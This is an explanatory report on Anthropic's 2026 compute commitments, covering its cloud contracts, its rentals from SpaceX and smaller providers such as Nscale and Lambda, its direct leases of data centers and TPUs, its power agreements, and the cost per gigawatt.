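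The minimum spending period began only in November 2026, a year after the companies signed, so little capacity is probably running under this contract yet. Some capacity may also arrive late. Microsoft rents some GPUs from other companies, and Sean reports that in late October Microsoft told investors that some of this rented capacity was behind schedule. It isn't clear whether any of it is meant for Anthropic. Anthropic can cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver, but it would then have to find servers elsewhere while they are scarce.

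### Running Claude on several families of chips

These contracts commit Anthropic to three different kinds of hardware, and AMD's GPUs will add a fourth. Running everything on one kind would be much simpler, but Anthropic says that using several lets it match each job to the chip that does it best and leaves customers less exposed to a failure on any one platform. Supply must be another reason, because a company that can use only Nvidia's GPUs has to wait for Nvidia, whereas Anthropic can also take TPUs and Trainium chips as Google and Amazon install them.

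Accounts differ somewhat on which chips Anthropic uses for which work. Converge Digest reports that it uses Trainium for large-scale initial training, TPUs for both training and inference, and Nvidia's GPUs for sudden peaks in demand and for business customers. SemiAnalysis considers Trainium attractive for inference and for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model to make successful ones more likely.

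The two accounts overlap more than they seem to. Much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into producing the model's attempts, which is the same work as answering a user, so a chip that is good at inference can do a large part of this training. Anthropic says it both trains and runs Claude on a range of hardware, so the division is probably looser than in Converge Digest's list.

The prospectus calls the software that assigns the work a "proprietary orchestration layer", according to Forlini. Anthropic has published little about how it works, but it has to track which chips are free, which models they have loaded, and how fast and how cheaply each can produce a token. It can then send a user's request to any suitable group of chips, perhaps on Google's hardware one minute and Amazon's the next. A large training run is much less flexible. It needs thousands of chips with very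 fast links between them for weeks at a time, so the software can't spread it across whichever chips are free.

Most of the engineering work comes before any of this scheduling. Engineers have to rewrite Claude's code for each family of chips and divide the model into pieces that suit the hardware. The best division for 64 Trainium2 chips with 6 terabytes of shared memory may work poorly on a pod of 9,216 TPUs. Engineers then have to check that Claude gives equally good answers on every kind of chip, because small differences in how chips round numbers can change a model's output. They have to repeat much of this work for each new model or generation of chip.

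Anthropic pays several times for most of this, while a company with one supplier pays once. The expense makes sense only because Anthropic's computing bills are so large. According to Sean's figures, it spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so software that saved even 5% would have been worth about $500 million that quarter.

The contracts limit how much Anthropic can save by moving work between suppliers. If Google's price per token rises above Amazon's, the software can send more requests to Amazon, but Anthropic still owes Google its minimum. Once spending on Google falls to that minimum, moving more work away saves nothing. The software is more useful when a supplier has an outage or delivers late. It also helps when Anthropic negotiates its next contract, because each supplier knows that Claude already runs on its rivals' chips.

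### Suppliers that are also competitors

Anthropic's prospectus warns that its suppliers could serve themselves first, and Google is the clearest case. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, develops the Gemini models using the same stock of chips that Anthropic rents from. If Google has fewer TPUs than it planned, it has to decide whether Gemini or Claude gets fewer.

A contract offers some protection, but a supplier could favor itself without clearly breaking one. For example, it could finish its own data halls first or give its own researchers the newest chips a few months early. Zinner explains that Anthropic can end the contracts if a supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. Ending a contract would be a poor remedy for a shortage, because Anthropic would lose the capacity it already had from that supplier.

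The suppliers also learn a good deal about Anthropic. To reserve capacity years ahead, Anthropic has to tell them roughly how fast it expects to grow. Amazon's chip designers get feedback directly from Claude's training. That feedback helps them design chips, but some of it could also help a company that builds competing models.

Dependence can also raise prices. The technology analyst Nick Patience argues that using several suppliers protects Anthropic but gives the big cloud companies, which own most of the capacity, considerable influence over its costs. This could eventually affect what Anthropic's customers pay.

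The strongest reason to accept these risks is that Anthropic needs more compute than it has. In April it admitted that rapid growth had hurt Claude's reliability at peak hours. The problem hadn't gone away by November, when the research firm Futurum found that in the previous 30 days usage limits had slowed or blocked work at 62% of companies using Claude. The figure was 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. Few companies besides the largest cloud providers can supply gigawatts of working servers, and Patience considers Anthropic's smaller suppliers less secure.

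The cloud companies need Anthropic too. By Sean's calculation, the $110 billion minimum in the Amazon contract equals about 19% of the roughly $578 billion of signed business that AWS had yet to deliver at the end of September. SemiAnalysis argues that winning a few very large AI customers helps a cloud company's chip business more than advanced software does. It cites Microsoft, whose AI lead over other clouds it attributed entirely to OpenAI.

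All three companies also own shares in Anthropic and sell Claude to their own cloud customers, more than 100,000 of them at Amazon alone. Microsoft offers Claude in its Copilot assistants. A supplier that gave Anthropic too few chips to run Claude would lose some of its own sales and reduce the value of its investment.

These incentives make it unlikely that any of the three would deliberately cut Anthropic off. They protect it less well against delays, because a cloud company could put its own models first for a few months and still keep Anthropic as a customer. Anthropic evidently sees the need for an alternative, since it expects Anthropic Direct, under which it leases chips itself, to make up a growing share of its compute investment.

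## The capacity rented from SpaceX and smaller cloud companies

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was short of compute, and most of the capacity in its new contracts with the largest cloud companies was still months away. SpaceX had GPUs that were already running. SpaceX told investors that renting them to Anthropic would earn money from idle capacity, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). Anthropic has also signed with several smaller cloud companies.

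Capacity that is ready now costs more. Under the terms SpaceX published in June, Anthropic would pay $15 billion a year for about 325,000 GPUs. At 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, the rate at Colossus 1, those GPUs would need roughly 450 megawatts. Nscale will charge half as much per year for about the same power, but its chips won't start running until late 2027, and the contract lasts six years. The comparison is rough because SpaceX's newer GPUs draw more power than its older ones.

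| Supplier | Reported cost | Term | Capacity | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029, with early exits from 2027 | About 325,000 GPUs in June, more since | Memphis area |
| Nscale | $45 billion | Six years | About 460 MW | West Virginia |
| Lambda | $35 billion | Six years | About 350 MW | Nueces County, Texas |
| Akamai | $11.6 billion | Seven years | General-purpose processors | Akamai's distributed network |
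| Volta | $10 billion | No figure | No figure | Norway |
| CoreWeave | $6.8 billion | Several years | No figure | No location |

### How the SpaceX deal grew

When Anthropic announced the deal on May 6, it said it would use all the capacity at Colossus 1 but gave no price or end date. SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public, and its final prospectus of June 12 listed a fee of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower rate in May and June while the capacity came online. *Anthropic and SpaceX*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), compares the two companies' filings.

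By then the deal had expanded to include GPUs at a second site, Colossus 2. Later reports often missed this; The Energy Mag's *Anthropic Secures 460 MW at Nscale Campus in $45 Billion Deal*, for example, still described the SpaceX agreement as a $45 billion rental of Colossus 1. The fee works out to about $3,850 per GPU per month, or $5.30 an hour, across all 325,000 GPUs. Counting only the 220,000 at Colossus 1 would make the rate look almost 50% higher.

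The $45 billion in the September tally was based on the June terms, but the companies kept amending their agreements until October. The maximum rose to $84.5 billion in the draft prospectus and to $120.5 billion in the version Anthropic published on October 26. Anthropic expects SpaceX to deliver all the capacity in December 2026. Anthropic will then pay about $3.1 billion a month, two and a half times the June rate. That is about $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as Anthropic's total compute and infrastructure expense in the third quarter.

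At the June price per GPU, $3.1 billion a month would rent about 800,000 GPUs. The actual number is probably lower, because newer chips usually cost more to rent. SpaceX may well have enough GPUs. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, plans to have more than a million, most of them Nvidia's Blackwell chips, running at Colossus 2 by the end of the year, according to 凤凰网.

The end date may have moved too. Anthropic now says only that the terms extend into 2029. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that, at $3.1 billion a month, the payments would not reach the $120.5 billion ceiling until between late July and early December 2029. If the contracts still end in May 2029, Anthropic will spend at least $5.8 billion, and perhaps $18.75 billion, less than the ceiling.

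### The least Anthropic would owe SpaceX

The contract runs for three years, but under the June terms either side could leave after about six months. Neither could give notice for the first three months, and after that either could leave on 90 days' notice. Anthropic's minimum bill was therefore less than $7.5 billion. The six-month minimum also fits Musk's description of the original arrangement in May as a 180-day lease.

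The minimum is higher now. The capacity falls under two agreements, with initial non-cancelable periods that end in January and March 2027. After those dates, either company can cancel on 90 days' written notice. Anthropic gives the $3.1 billion monthly fee only as a total for both agreements, so working out the minimum takes some assumptions:

- SpaceX delivers everything by December 1, 2026, and the full fee applies from that day.
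- Each agreement accounts for half of the fee.
- The initial periods end at the start of January and March, and Anthropic gives notice on those days.
- Anthropic pays no penalty for leaving.

The first agreement would then end around the start of April and the second around the end of May. From December onward, Anthropic would pay $1.55 billion a month on each agreement, for four months on the first and six on the second, or $15.5 billion in total. An uneven split of the fee could raise or lower this total by up to about $3 billion. If the initial periods last until the end of January and March, the total would rise by about another $3 billion.

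The assumption about penalties has some support. In June, SpaceX told the SEC that either party could leave "without adverse contractual consequences", although it was describing the earlier version of the agreements.

Anthropic has also been paying since May. SpaceX's accounts show about $5.03 billion of third-quarter revenue from a "Customer B", which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic. Anthropic paid at most $2.5 billion for May and June, and probably between $3.4 billion and $6.2 billion for October and November, depending on how quickly the new capacity arrived. Adding these amounts to the $15.5 billion gives roughly $24 billion to $29 billion, less than a quarter of the $120.5 billion ceiling.

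### A supplier that could take the chips back

SpaceX has the same right to cancel, and it develops Grok, a rival to Claude. Musk wrote in May that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's." A few days later, SpaceX told the SEC that if the agreements ended, it could easily rent the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. It already has other compute customers, including Google and the startup Reflection AI, as 龙 reports in *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光，最高达845亿美元较此前披露翻倍*.

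Anthropic could therefore have only 90 days to replace a very large amount of compute. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have made much longer commitments, so they can't as easily leave Anthropic with so little time.

SpaceX would lose a lot of money by canceling, though. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the yearly value of Anthropic's commitment at 63% of SpaceX's revenue, and training Grok on those GPUs would bring in nothing at first. SpaceX seems more likely to threaten to cancel and ask for a higher rent, particularly if GPUs are still scarce in 2027. If GPUs become plentiful, Anthropic can use the same clause to ask for a lower rent.

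### Nscale in West Virginia

The $80 billion listed for neoclouds in the September tally is the total of Anthropic's deals with Nscale and Lambda. Unlike SpaceX, neither had the capacity ready when it signed.

Nscale is a London company that launched in 2024. In August 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay Nscale about $45 billion over six years for the first building at its Monarch campus in West Virginia, Channel Insider reported. The building will hold Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Microsoft had signed a letter of intent for the site in March but dropped the plan during the summer, which made room for Anthropic.

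The full campus will have three buildings, 1.35 GW of capacity and its own power plant. It should cost about $71 billion, including $47 billion for chips. Anthropic's building accounts for about a third of the power, so the building's share of the cost would be around $24 billion. Anthropic's payments would be almost twice that, leaving money for interest, electricity and staff.

Nscale has to spend much of the $24 billion before Anthropic starts paying. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that the contract is worth about 23 times Nscale's annual revenue. Nscale's income is too small to pay for the building, so it has to borrow against the contract, as neoclouds commonly do.

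Nscale had not secured the money by mid-November. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026), the contract requires Nscale to use its "best efforts" to obtain financing. Such a promise generally obliges a company to try hard but doesn't guarantee success. Patience puts the amount that depends on this financing at up to $44.6 billion, nearly the whole deal. If lenders refuse, Anthropic probably won't owe that money, but it will have to find another 460 megawatts.

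### Lambda in Texas

Anthropic agreed at the end of August to pay Lambda $35 billion for compute at the Hut 8 site in Texas. The price first came from an unnamed source, according to CNA's *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic signs $35 bln computing deal with startup backed by Nvidia* gives the term as six years.

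Reports disagree about the size of the Lambda deal. 정 (2026), in *앤트로픽, 美 데이터센터 47조원 계약…700㎿ 확보*, gives 700 megawatts, while Slashdot's *Anthropic Signs $35 Billion Cloud Deal With Nvidia-Backed Lambda* (2026) gives roughly 350. The lower number is more likely because it matches the 352-megawatt lease that Hut 8 announced in July. It would also mean that Lambda charges almost the same per megawatt as Nscale, whereas at 700 megawatts Lambda would be charging about half as much.

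Anthropic's filing later confirmed the $34.9 billion price of the Lambda deal. The filing also suggests that Anthropic has a second, smaller contract with Lambda, because Cape Fear Advisors describes the $34.9 billion as only part of the Lambda commitment. According to Parekh, the draft prospectus put Nscale and Lambda together at up to $86 billion. That is $6.5 billion more than the two known deals, which would leave room for another contract.

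Anthropic disclosed on November 10 that Lambda had missed a deadline under the large contract, which gives Anthropic the right to cancel. 金融界's *Anthropic新增约100亿美元算力采购承诺 Lambda协议存取消风险* (2026) reports that Lambda failed to finish the data center in time, but Patience describes a lease deadline. Patience is probably right, because Hut 8 had announced its own lease for the site only four months earlier, too recently for anyone to expect a finished building, and the November 2 version of the filing already made the deal depend on Lambda securing a lease.

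Nvidia holds the lease on the building, so Lambda presumably needs a sublease, which may have become harder to get. Patience notes that Nvidia said in November its support for neoclouds would be "disciplined and selective", with commitments that apply only after a neocloud has its own financing and working capacity.

Anthropic says it does not currently intend to cancel. Sites with a large power supply are hard to find, and a new supplier would probably need at least as long to build. The right to cancel also helps Anthropic if it wants to renegotiate the price or delivery date.

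### CoreWeave, Akamai and Volta

CoreWeave announced a multi-year deal with Anthropic on April 10, 2026, and the press valued it at $6.8 billion. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found the deal in a CoreWeave press release but not in CoreWeave's securities filings, and Anthropic's prospectus doesn't mention it either.

The CoreWeave price makes it harder to work out which deals the September tally includes. The larger deals add up to $505 billion, and the published total is $517 billion. CoreWeave's $6.8 billion and a $5 billion AMD server deal listed by Channel Insider would fill that gap just as well as the Volta and Akamai deals do.

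On September 24, after The Information had published its total, Akamai announced a seven-year contract for $11.6 billion, compared with the $1.8 billion first reported. Akamai is known for delivering websites from servers close to their visitors. The contract is for general-purpose processors, or CPUs, the same kind of chip as the Graviton cores in the Amazon deal.

Anthropic could buy another $9 billion of services over the seven years, bringing the total to about $20 billion, according to Telecompaper's *Akamai signs USD 11.6 bln cloud contract with Anthropic*. Akamai has given Anthropic a reason to buy more by issuing it a warrant, which is a right to buy shares on set terms, for a stake of up to 5%. Each extra $3 billion of purchases makes more of the warrant usable. KSL's *Akamai signs $11.6 billion cloud deal with Anthropic* reported that Akamai's shares rose 22% in extended trading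 after the announcement. Anthropic could therefore profit from its own order's effect on the share price.

Little is public about Volta's contract beyond its price and location. Anthropic kept adding suppliers after the September tally. One was Rum Group, which signed a $13.7 billion compute agreement with Anthropic in mid-September.

### Short-term compute in the third quarter

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, just over half of its total compute and infrastructure expense. Rijo quotes the company as saying that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts.

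Anthropic doesn't name the supplier, but most of the money probably went to SpaceX, since Customer B's $5.03 billion is almost the same amount for the same three months. A contract that can run into 2029 could still count as short-term if the period Anthropic can't cancel lasts only a few months. Cape Fear Advisors notes the match but doesn't treat it as proof, because neither company's filing connects the two figures. Anthropic may also have rented some servers from other companies for short periods.

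If Customer B is Anthropic, it was already using more capacity than the June agreement covered. Three months at $1.25 billion a month would have cost $3.75 billion, about $1.3 billion less than SpaceX received from Customer B.

Anthropic needed the extra compute because its business was growing faster than its long-term capacity. Revenue rose 47% from the second quarter to the third, while a new data center takes a year or more to build. Without the rented GPUs, Anthropic would have had to limit its customers more strictly or take chips from research. Compute and infrastructure costs rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue, and Anthropic named the short-term compute as one of the main causes of its operating loss that quarter.

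Anthropic plans to replace this compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated facilities open. Cape Fear Advisors assumes that Anthropic would end the SpaceX agreements first, because they cost the most per month and are the easiest to leave. But the earliest exit dates are in April and May 2027, several months before Nscale expects to start, and Lambda's site may open even later. Amazon's new chips and the first of Google's could fill some of the gap if they arrive on time. Even then, Anthropic would have to replace the SpaceX capacity while demand for Claude is probably still growing, so it will likely keep at least part of that capacity beyond the spring and pay well over the $15.5 billion minimum.

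## The data centers and chips that Anthropic leases directly

When Anthropic rents servers from a cloud company, the price includes that company's profit on the building, the chips and the power. Anthropic can avoid part of this markup through Anthropic Direct, in which it leases the chips itself and houses them in data centers that partners build and run.

Anthropic pays a cloud company only for what it delivers, but under Anthropic Direct, a delay at one supplier could leave Anthropic paying another for chips it has nowhere to install.

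Anthropic does not own the data centers or chips in Anthropic Direct either. It spreads its payments over many years, and the landlords and leasing companies keep the buildings and chips. A company that bought its own data centers would need the money at the start, but it would still have the buildings and the old chips after it finished paying.

Forlini dates the first purchases and leases for Anthropic Direct to around September 30, 2026, but Anthropic signed its lease with TeraWulf in July. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025) had already described the Fluidstack project as the first major build-out that Anthropic took on directly.

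### One site in Kentucky

TeraWulf, which develops data centers on old industrial sites, is building one for Anthropic in Hawesville, Kentucky. An aluminum smelter there used about 480 megawatts around the clock until it closed in 2022. It left behind a working substation and several high-voltage power lines, which could take years to build at a new site. TeraWulf bought the property in February 2026 for about $302 million, including the value of a minority stake it gave the seller, according to Data Center Frontier's *TeraWulf’s $19B Anthropic Lease Puts Its Brownfield AI Strategy to the Test*.

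TeraWulf signed the power contract first. On March 20, it agreed to buy up to 482 megawatts from two local electricity cooperatives for 15 years, with five-year extensions. TeraWulf's *Energy Plan Submitted to the Kentucky Energy and Environment Cabinet* sets out the terms. The cooperatives buy the electricity on the regional wholesale market and pass on the exact cost. TeraWulf pays for any upgrades to the power lines and must provide security worth twice its highest expected monthly bill. In a grid emergency, the cooperatives can cut the data center's power before anyone else's. State regulators had not yet approved the contract when TeraWulf filed the plan.

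Anthropic signed the 20-year building lease on July 6 and can renew it twice, for five years each time. TeraWulf (2026) expects about $19 billion in rent over the first 20 years. The building will supply 401 megawatts to the computers, and most of the remaining power will go to cooling and other equipment. Anthropic will start paying rent on each part of the building when TeraWulf delivers that part. The first part should be ready in the second half of 2027 and the rest by early 2028.

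TeraWulf will spend $3.5 billion to $4.0 billion on the buildings and permanent equipment. It expects Anthropic to fund about $10 billion of servers. That estimate may be too low, because 401 megawatts of chips would cost about $14 billion at the price per megawatt that Nscale expects to pay in West Virginia.

Anthropic can choose the chips after it signs the building lease. Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic arranges compute 12 to 18 months before needing it. On that schedule, it would have had to choose the first chips for Hawesville during 2026. It can lease them from a chip supplier or from a finance company that buys them for the purpose. Anthropic's existing chip leases run for five years, so a building like this one could hold four successive sets of chips over 20 years.

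TeraWulf will own and operate the building with about 95 employees, and Anthropic will have its own staff there. At other sites, Fluidstack installs and runs the equipment.

### Why the building comes first

Anthropic says its strategy is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments" (accelerators are AI chips). It says it has underestimated its compute needs in the past, and that customers consistently want more than it can supply. Leasing extra space protects Anthropic if it underestimates again, and costs much less than leasing extra chips.

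The rent at Hawesville averages about $2.4 million a year per megawatt. Riot Platforms' deal with Anthropic, worth $9.1 billion over 20 years for 191 megawatts, comes to the same rate. 22V Research (2026), which advises investors, uses about $2 million for a "powered shell", a finished building with electricity but no chips.

Chips cost more than three times as much per year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a $34.5 billion loan package that pays for more than 1 GW of Google's TPUs, which Anthropic leases for five years. Spread over those five years, the purchase price is a little under $7 million per megawatt per year, and interest adds roughly another $1 million.

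If Anthropic leased a building and then found it didn't need the capacity, it would owe the rent and some power charges, but it could avoid the larger bill for chips as long as it hadn't signed a chip lease.

### Fluidstack and the other landlords

Anthropic announced the $50 billion Fluidstack project in November 2025, expecting the sites to open throughout 2026 and create about 800 permanent jobs. It did not give their capacity at the time, but Epoch AI has since identified five sites totaling 1.43 GW.

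| Site | Developer | Capacity for computers | Tenant of the building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | Fluidstack |
| Hawesville, Kentucky | TeraWulf | 401 MW | Anthropic |
| Lake Mariner, New York | TeraWulf | 378 MW | Fluidstack |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | Fluidstack |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | Fluidstack |
| Riot's site | Riot Platforms | 191 MW | Anthropic |
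| Abernathy, Texas | Fluidstack and partners | 168 MW | Fluidstack |

At the five Fluidstack sites, a developer builds and owns the data center, Fluidstack rents it, and Anthropic pays Fluidstack for the space and for running the equipment. Fluidstack's lease at Lake Mariner runs for ten years, with two five-year extension options. Its lease at Abernathy runs for 25 years at a total rent of about $9.5 billion, or $2.3 million per megawatt per year, which is close to the rate Anthropic will pay in Kentucky.

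Anthropic leases the Hawesville data center without Fluidstack as an intermediary. That should save Anthropic whatever Fluidstack adds to the rent, but it also makes Anthropic directly responsible for a 20-year lease.

The $50 billion appears to cover chips as well as buildings. Epoch AI found about $15.2 billion of loans for the five buildings, which together with the $34.5 billion for TPUs makes $49.7 billion. If so, the announced figure is the cost of building the project. Anthropic will pay rent instead, and its total rent over the full leases could be more or less than $50 billion.

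More buildings will come from Theseus Infrastructure, the company through which Macquarie and GIC will own the data centers they fund for Anthropic. According to Macquarie (2026), Anthropic will be the anchor tenant, the main tenant whose lease makes a project worth building. Anthropic also signed preliminary leases with American developers before the summer. They total more than a gigawatt, according to Particle News' *Anthropic Signs 12 Preliminary US Data‑Center Leases Totaling Over 1 GW*, a summary of June press reports. Hawesville may have been one of them, so adding that gigawatt to the table could count Hawesville twice.

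### The chips from Broadcom and AMD

Anthropic's largest chip leases are with Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. An Anthropic subsidiary owes the rent every quarter, though it can cover some of it with credit from Broadcom (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

The leases probably pay for the 3.5 GW of capacity in Broadcom's April agreement. Their $125.2 billion would buy about 3.6 GW at the price of the TPUs for the Fluidstack sites.

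A second article, Rijo's *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (2026), gives a total of $161.2 billion for the Broadcom leases. There are at least two ways to explain the extra $36 billion:

- It could be interest. Over five years, $36 billion of interest on $125.2 billion works out to a rate of 9% to 10%, and Broadcom normally charges Anthropic 9% on its credit.
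- It could be the lease on the first gigawatt of TPUs, which cost about $35 billion. A separate finance company owns those chips, but Broadcom helped arrange the deal and guarantees most of the debt.

Both explanations fit the numbers well, and they can't both account for the whole difference.

AMD's price of more than $20 billion seems too low for the full 2 GW of GPUs, because $20 billion would buy only about 0.6 GW at the TPU price. AMD may charge less per gigawatt, but more likely the $20 billion covers a first batch and Anthropic can decide later whether to take the rest.

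The first TPUs, the probable 3.5 GW from Broadcom and AMD's full 2 GW add up to at least 6.5 GW of chips, but the buildings in the table have room for only about 2 GW. Google may house some of the TPUs in its own data centers, Theseus could take others, and Anthropic may have leases that no landlord has announced. Still, Anthropic seems to have committed to many of these chips without a publicly known building to put them in, which is the reverse of the strategy it describes.

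### What is running today

Anthropic says the first Anthropic Direct data center began operating in 2026, but the reports on its filing don't name the site. It could be Abernathy, which Fluidstack and its partners expected to deliver in the second half of the year, or Lake Mariner.

The first TPUs had started to arrive by August, when Epoch AI described a schedule of about 16 deliveries over a little more than a year. The lenders pay as the equipment arrives, and they expected to have paid out about $24 billion, or 70% of the total, by the summer of 2027, so a large part of the first gigawatt was still to come. Hawesville and AMD's GPUs won't provide any compute until 2027. Anthropic still gets most of its compute from cloud companies.

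### Twenty-year power contracts

Payments under Anthropic's 20-year agreements for power and data centers rise each year, but the reports on the filing don't give the rate. At 3% a year, for example, the payment in the last year would be 75% higher than in the first.

The agreements include take-or-pay terms, so Anthropic must pay even if it doesn't use the capacity. That makes it easier for the developer to borrow.

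On-site gas generators avoid the wait for a grid connection, but there is no cap on what Anthropic pays for their fuel. A typical plant burns about 8 million British thermal units (Btu) of gas per megawatt-hour, so every increase of $1 per million Btu would add about $70 million a year to the cost of running a gigawatt. A $5 increase would add $350 million a year, compared with the nearly $8 billion a year that a gigawatt of TPUs costs, so high gas prices are unlikely to make a site not worth running.

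Hawesville has no generators, but it has a similar risk because its electricity comes from the wholesale market. TeraWulf's tax estimates imply a power bill of about $233 million a year at full load, or roughly $55 per megawatt-hour. If the market price doubled, the extra cost would equal about a quarter of the average yearly rent. Tenants usually pay for the power they use, so Anthropic would probably pay most of the increase.

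Anthropic has also guaranteed the power contract of a colocation provider, a company that rents out space for other companies' servers. If the provider doesn't pay for its electricity, Anthropic could owe up to $500 million.

Anthropic has also publicly promised to cover any increase in consumers' electricity prices that its data centers cause, which is a harder cost to estimate. It says it will pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect the data centers and try to bring enough new power plants online to match their demand. Where there isn't enough new power, it says it will work with utilities and outside experts to estimate how much its demand has raised prices, and cover the increase.

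That estimate could be hard to make. In Kentucky, TeraWulf argues that local customers are protected because it pays the full market cost of its power and the cooperatives' own plants won't serve the data center. But 482 megawatts of new demand could raise prices for other utilities that buy from the same regional market. Separating that effect from the effects of weather, fuel prices and other companies' data centers would require a model, and the result would depend on the model's assumptions.

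The promise applies directly only to data centers that partners develop for Anthropic's own work. For capacity it leases in existing data centers, Anthropic says only that it is "exploring further ways" to deal with the effect on prices. The new buildings under Anthropic Direct should therefore be covered by a stronger commitment than capacity like Colossus 1.

### Lower cost in exchange for more risk

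Anthropic expects leasing directly to bring "long-term economic advantages", and the available prices support that. TPUs cost about $8 million per megawatt per year, the building adds $2.4 million, and electricity at the Hawesville price adds about $0.6 million, for a total of about $11 million. 22V Research puts recent deals with Nscale and Lambda at about $16 million, so leasing the chips and the building separately looks roughly 30% cheaper.

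The real saving is probably smaller, because the $11 million leaves out the operator's fee and the cost of Anthropic's staff. A megawatt of TPUs also may not do the same amount of work as a megawatt of Nvidia's newest GPUs, and Nscale and Lambda charge for taking on the risk that construction runs late.

Under Anthropic Direct, Anthropic bears more of that risk. It doesn't pay rent on an unfinished building, but its chip lease could start before the building is ready. If 100 megawatts of TPUs had to wait for a building, Anthropic would pay about $65 million a month for idle chips. It could limit the loss by sending the chips to another site, if it had one with enough power and the right cooling.

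Control is a clearer benefit. Anthropic can design a building around its own work and choose which chips to install. Google or Amazon can make a cloud customer wait for servers to supply its own researchers first, but neither can easily take back chips that Anthropic has leased and installed in someone else's building.

The case that leasing directly makes Anthropic less dependent on rivals is weaker. Most of the chips that Anthropic has leased so far are TPUs, which Google designs. 22V Research estimates that custom chips from Broadcom will make up more than 70% of Anthropic's compute by the end of the decade. Google also backs Fluidstack's rent payments, and at Lake Mariner it could take over the lease if Fluidstack stopped paying. Anthropic would need less from Google's cloud business but would still rely on Google for chips and for some of its landlords' financing. AMD's GPUs would reduce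 that reliance if Anthropic took the full 2 GW.

Under any long contract, chips may become obsolete before the term ends, but that risk is harder to pass on to a supplier when Anthropic leases the chips directly. Its deal with Amazon includes an option on later generations of Trainium, while a five-year TPU lease that starts in 2027 presumably covers the same chips until 2032. By then, newer chips may do several times as much work with the same power, and Anthropic's competitors could be using them while Anthropic is still paying for the old ones.

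The building leases and power contracts run much longer than the chip leases. If demand for Claude fell in the early 2030s, Anthropic could let the chip leases expire and not replace them. It would still owe up to 15 more years of rent and power payments, unless it found another company to take over the space.

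## How contracted gigawatts differ from working data centers

Most of the 14.8 GW in the September tally does not exist yet. Anthropic had about 1.4 GW running at the end of 2025, by the best public estimate, and probably around twice that by the third quarter of 2026. Companies and reporters use gigawatts for at least four different things:

- Capacity that Anthropic may take. AMD's "up to 2 GW" of GPUs is a maximum, and Anthropic may stop well short of it.
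- Capacity under contract, which the supplier has agreed to deliver and Anthropic has agreed to pay for, such as the 401 megawatts at Hawesville.
- Built capacity, where the building has power and cooling but may not have all its chips.
- Running capacity, where the chips are installed and working.

One site can be at several of these stages at once. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts Amazon's New Carlisle campus, the main site of Project Rainier, at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026. That is the largest capacity of any AI data center Epoch tracks, but only a little over half of the 1,925 megawatts it projects for the campus in 2028. Large sites usually open in phases, and companies don't always say when each phase will be ready, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

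The 1,037 megawatts is the power the site can draw, so even this figure is closer to built capacity than to running capacity. Epoch sometimes has to infer such figures from the cooling equipment visible in satellite photographs, and about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Chips also take time to install. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that chips start running about six weeks to six months after Nvidia records their sale.

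### The power that reaches the chips

A data center needs more electricity than its computers use, mainly because it has to cool them. Epoch calls the power for the computing hardware IT power. It estimates a site's total power by multiplying IT power by about 1.2 at data centers run by the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 elsewhere, unless it has better information.

Parekh reports that River Bend, the Hut 8 campus in Louisiana where Anthropic will use TPUs, draws 330 megawatts to deliver 245 to the computers. That is about 1.35 megawatts drawn for each megawatt delivered. The ratio is 1.2 at Hawesville, where TeraWulf can buy 482 megawatts to supply 401.

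AI chips get only part of a data center's IT power. The rest goes to other server components and the network. To estimate the total power needs of all the AI chips sold, Epoch AI multiplies each chip's rated power by 2.5 to cover everything else, including cooling. By that rule, a site that draws 1 GW can run chips rated at 400 MW in total.

The September tally of 14.8 GW probably mixes site power and IT power. If all of it were IT power, the sites would need about 18 to 21 GW of electricity. If all of it were site power, only about 11 to 12 GW would reach the computers.

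### What a gigawatt costs per year

Dividing $517 billion by 14.8 GW gives about $35 billion per gigawatt. This average combines mismatched deals, and it adds up payments made over periods ranging from three to twenty years. Dividing each deal's value by both its gigawatts and its length in years gives a price per gigawatt per year.

| Deal | Total per GW | Term | Per GW per year | What the figure covers |
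|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, June terms | About $100 billion | Three years | About $33 billion | Working servers, available at once |
| Nscale | $98 billion | Six years | $16 billion | Working servers from late 2027 |
| Riot | $48 billion | 20 years | $2.4 billion | A building with a power supply |
| Amazon | $20 billion | Ten years | $2 billion | Minimum spending divided by maximum capacity |

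With $35 billion, Anthropic could rent a gigawatt from Nscale for a little over two years. The same money would rent a gigawatt from Riot for more than 14 years, but Anthropic would have to get the chips separately.

Nscale's total price per gigawatt is only twice Riot's, but Riot's total covers 14 more years. Per year, Nscale's price per gigawatt is almost seven times as high.

A short contract can also raise the yearly price, because chips lose value quickly and the owner has less time to earn back their cost. The short contract and immediate delivery help explain SpaceX's high price.

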